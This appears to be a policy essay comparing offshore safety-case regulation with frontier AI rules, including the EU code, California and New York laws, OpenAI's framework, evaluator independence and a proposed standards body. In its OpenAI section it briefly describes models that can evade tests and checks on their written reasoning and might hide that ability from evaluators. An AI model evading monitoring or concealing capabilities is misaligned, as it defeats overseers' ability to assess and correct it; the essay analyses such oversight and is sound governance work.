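The weakest part of the scheme is probably the five-yearly review. The operator submits a summary, and under the regulator's guidance no further action is needed if the inspector does not reply. The lack of a reply may mean that an inspector studied the review and found nothing wrong, or that nobody opened it. Specialists assessing a change are also told they need not reassess information the regulator has already accepted. This saves time but depends on somebody noticing when a change undermines an old claim.

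### AI laws in Europe, California and New York

No AI law described here makes a developer wait for a regulator to accept its safety case. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It puts binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 offers one way to meet them.

Under the code's safety chapter, a developer must send a Model Report to the European Commission's AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. In the report, the developer must justify in detail why the model's "systemic" (large-scale) risks are acceptable, state the safety margins, and list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This list is particularly useful to reviewers because they can use it to decide when to reopen a claim. If a developer writes that the risk is acceptable "as long as users cannot switch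 off the monitor", reviewers should reopen the claim if users become able to do so.

The code also requires testing by qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched properly and found nobody suitable. The second exception is realistic because few people can do this work, but it is most likely to apply to new and unusual dangers, where an outside opinion would be most valuable.

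The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, have experts test a model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore stop people from relying on a bad claim, but usually only after they have started. An offshore inspector has the case for six months before the platform starts up, while the AI Office may receive a Model Report on launch day. The code also has no equivalent of the numbered offshore issues, although officials can ask about any claim.

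Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has required large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, and a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. The report summarises the company's risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them. Nobody approves either document, but the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk or does not follow its own framework. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, with revenue just above $500 million.

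A company does not break the Californian law by making a weak argument. If it honestly reports that it tested a model with puzzles that reveal little about real attacks, it has complied. The law also makes vague promises safer than precise ones. A company that promises to have every model tested by two outside laboratories can be fined for using only one, but it would face much less risk of a fine if it had promised outside testing "where appropriate".

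New York's RAISE Act, effective 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach. It creates a state office to oversee developers and requires them to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

The White House accord of September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force, so a company that ignored its auditor would not risk a fine, though it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Mishandling Of Sensitive Information*, which also reports criticism that the accord relied heavily on voluntary self-regulation.

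| Rules | What the company writes | Who examines it | Must it answer objections to single claims? | Who can block reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore regulations | A safety case | Government specialists, with a verifier for critical equipment | Yes, one by one under the regulator's procedure | The regulator, before and during operation |
| EU AI Act and code | A Model Report | The AI Office, and in most cases outside evaluators | Only when officials ask | The Commission, mostly after release |
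| California's SB 53 | A framework and a transparency report | The public and the attorney general | No | Nobody in advance |
| New York's RAISE Act | A framework and incident reports | A state office | No | Nobody in advance |
| White House accord | Voluntary internal controls | An external auditor and a board committee | No legal duty | Nobody by law |

### OpenAI's response to the rules

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is meant to satisfy the Californian law and the European code. It defines systemic risk to include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

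For three of these, OpenAI ranks models in three tiers. In the top tier for cyberattacks, for example, a model can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Before deployment, OpenAI tests whether a model may have reached a new tier and then makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence. If OpenAI cannot rule out a higher tier, it may treat the model as having reached that tier. This is sensible because missing evidence then leads to stronger safeguards.

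If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company writes a justification that includes the foreseeable conditions under which it might no longer hold, as the European code requires. The framework gives no general figure or test for "acceptable", so a reviewer could check whether OpenAI had written a justification but would struggle to show that its conclusion was wrong.

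Harmful manipulation has no settled tiers. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and expects to deal with most of this risk by monitoring models after release. Like the template's claim about novel cyberattacks, a claim that the risk is acceptable at launch then depends largely on a promise to detect problems later. This may be reasonable for political propaganda, which develops over weeks, but a reviewer would want to know how soon monitoring would detect it.

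The tiers for loss of control have a different problem. A model in the middle tier can reliably evade a variety of tests, including checks on its written reasoning, so it might also hide that ability from the tests used to assign its tier. METR had the same worry about Claude Opus 4.6.

OpenAI commits itself to very little outside review. It "may" seek input from external experts, who can test safeguards or advise its Safety Advisory Group, and their recommendations inform the justification "as available and appropriate". An outsider could hardly show that the company had broken a promise worded this way. The code is firmer, and OpenAI may well do more in practice than it promises in its public summary.

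OpenAI will consider every six months whether to update the Model Reports for its most capable models. It does not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. The exception for a coming release saves paperwork on a model about to be replaced, but customers may keep using the old model for a long time, and the argument for its safety would then be out of date.

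### Pay, access and the right to publish

An auditor who depends on a company for money or information has reasons to be lenient with it. This problem also affects offshore verifiers, who work within a scheme that the operator sets up. The regulations limit it by barring verifiers from examining anything for which they have been responsible and requiring them to be sufficiently independent of the managers responsible for it. The operator must also give verifiers the information and authority they need to do the work. The regulator can still refuse the case, whatever the verifier concludes.

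AI evaluators mostly have to negotiate these conditions with each company. For the 2026 reviews of Anthropic's reports, METR accepted a general veto over publication. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, six days in its offices to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. The two organisations learned a good deal, but OpenAI set the time limit.

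Two Californian bills from 2025 proposed state oversight of AI auditors and certifiers. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified companies would have gained some protection from lawsuits over harm. AB 1405, as introduced, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given people a way to report their misconduct. Registration makes a bad auditor easier to trace, though it does little to show that an auditor is competent. Legal protection is riskier because it gives companies a strong reason to get certified and, unless the state is willing to remove licences, an equally strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

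Reviewers' capacity may be the hardest problem. The offshore regulator has a team of specialists and up to 180 days for each new platform. AI developers release models much more often, and METR has admitted it lacked the expertise to judge some of Anthropic's claims. More money would help, but the people best able to assess frontier models often work for the companies that build them, or have recently left.

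### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

The two sides disagree about the reason for the firings. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not tell him what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes he was fired for spending months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean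 it suspected him of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. The researchers also wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI said the three safety researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, and that their dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Its statement, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, refers to a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" but gives no details. OpenAI also said it was completing contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them in the company.

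The accounts may overlap, since an employee could break a confidentiality rule by giving an evaluator useful information. Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the three shared and what the rules allowed. OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping personnel matters private, but its silence leaves the remaining staff to guess what they may share. A cautious engineer will probably tell an evaluator less as a result, even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct.

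Clear rules would protect both the company's secrets and its staff. A contract with an evaluator could list the kinds of documents and data employees may share, name someone to settle doubtful requests within a day, and bar the company from punishing anyone who follows the procedure. Offshore law goes further by requiring the operator to supply the additional information a regulator needs before it can accept a case, so inspectors do not have to rely on an engineer who is willing to take a risk to help them.

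### A standards body for frontier AI

In a plan published in mid-2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called for a common standards body to review AI companies' models. It would resemble FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, AI companies would pay for the body, but independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board. It would test models for deception and for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology. Companies would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States.

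At that later stage the body could refuse a release, as the offshore regulator can refuse a platform. But thirty days is a sixth of the time OMAR allows for a production platform, and it might be too short to send a disputed claim back for a new experiment. Someone would still have to judge whether a model that passed the tests was safe enough for a particular use.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, like the one that regulates American aviation. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, opposes a regulator controlled by the White House. He thinks AI companies already have internal safety systems but lack independent standards and auditing. A body funded by the companies' fees may give way to them, just as an agency may give way to the president.

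OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create an AI standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Its planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to a report by the technology news site The Information, cited in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

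The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look somewhat stronger than it is. American law in effect requires most stockbrokers to belong to FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business. An AI company could leave a voluntary body if it disliked a verdict. The plan also has no obvious way to make Chinese developers submit their models, even though Hassabis wants the rules to apply to models from every country.

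### Independent checks and false assurance

Independent reviewers can catch mistakes that insiders miss. Anthropic's mistake about its own training, for example, came to light through METR's questions. Outsiders also have less to lose from a delayed launch, and they may ask basic questions that insiders stopped asking years ago. Authors will probably write a claim more carefully if they expect an outsider to check it.

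On the other side, a reviewer's approval can make everyone else less careful. QinetiQ's signature probably had this effect on the Nimrod project, and a more competent auditor can do similar damage. In an invented example, one safety case in ten has a fatal flaw, and an auditor catches half of the flawed cases without ever rejecting a sound one. Of 100 cases, 95 pass, and 5 of those are flawed:

5 / 95 ≈ 5%

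The audit has roughly halved the risk. But suppose that the companies, knowing an auditor will look, check their own work less and produce twice as many flawed cases. Then 20 cases in 100 are flawed, the auditor catches 10, and 90 pass:

10 / 90 ≈ 11%

An approved case is now slightly more likely to be flawed than an unaudited case was before, yet people trust it more. With this auditor, the benefit disappears once the share of flawed cases rises from 10 per cent to about 18.

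That is an argument for better audits more than for no audits. If the auditor caught 90 per cent of flawed cases, only about 2 per cent of the approved ones would be flawed, even with the careless companies. But nobody knows what share of flawed cases auditors catch in frontier AI. An offshore inspector can draw on decades of fires, blowouts and failed valves to judge which arguments deserve suspicion. AI evaluators have only a few years of incidents and no agreed way to show that a capable model has no harmful aims. Their approval of such a claim should therefore count for much less than an engineer's approval of a pump.

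The form of the verdict also affects how far people over-trust it. A certificate that reads "safe" may lead people to rely on every claim in the case, including those the auditor never examined. A list of the claims examined, the evidence behind each and the objections still open is harder to misread, though also harder to summarise for the public. OMAR's numbered issues already give its staff and the operator much of this information. Its acceptance letter could usefully begin with HSE's warning that acceptance does not mean the installation is safe.
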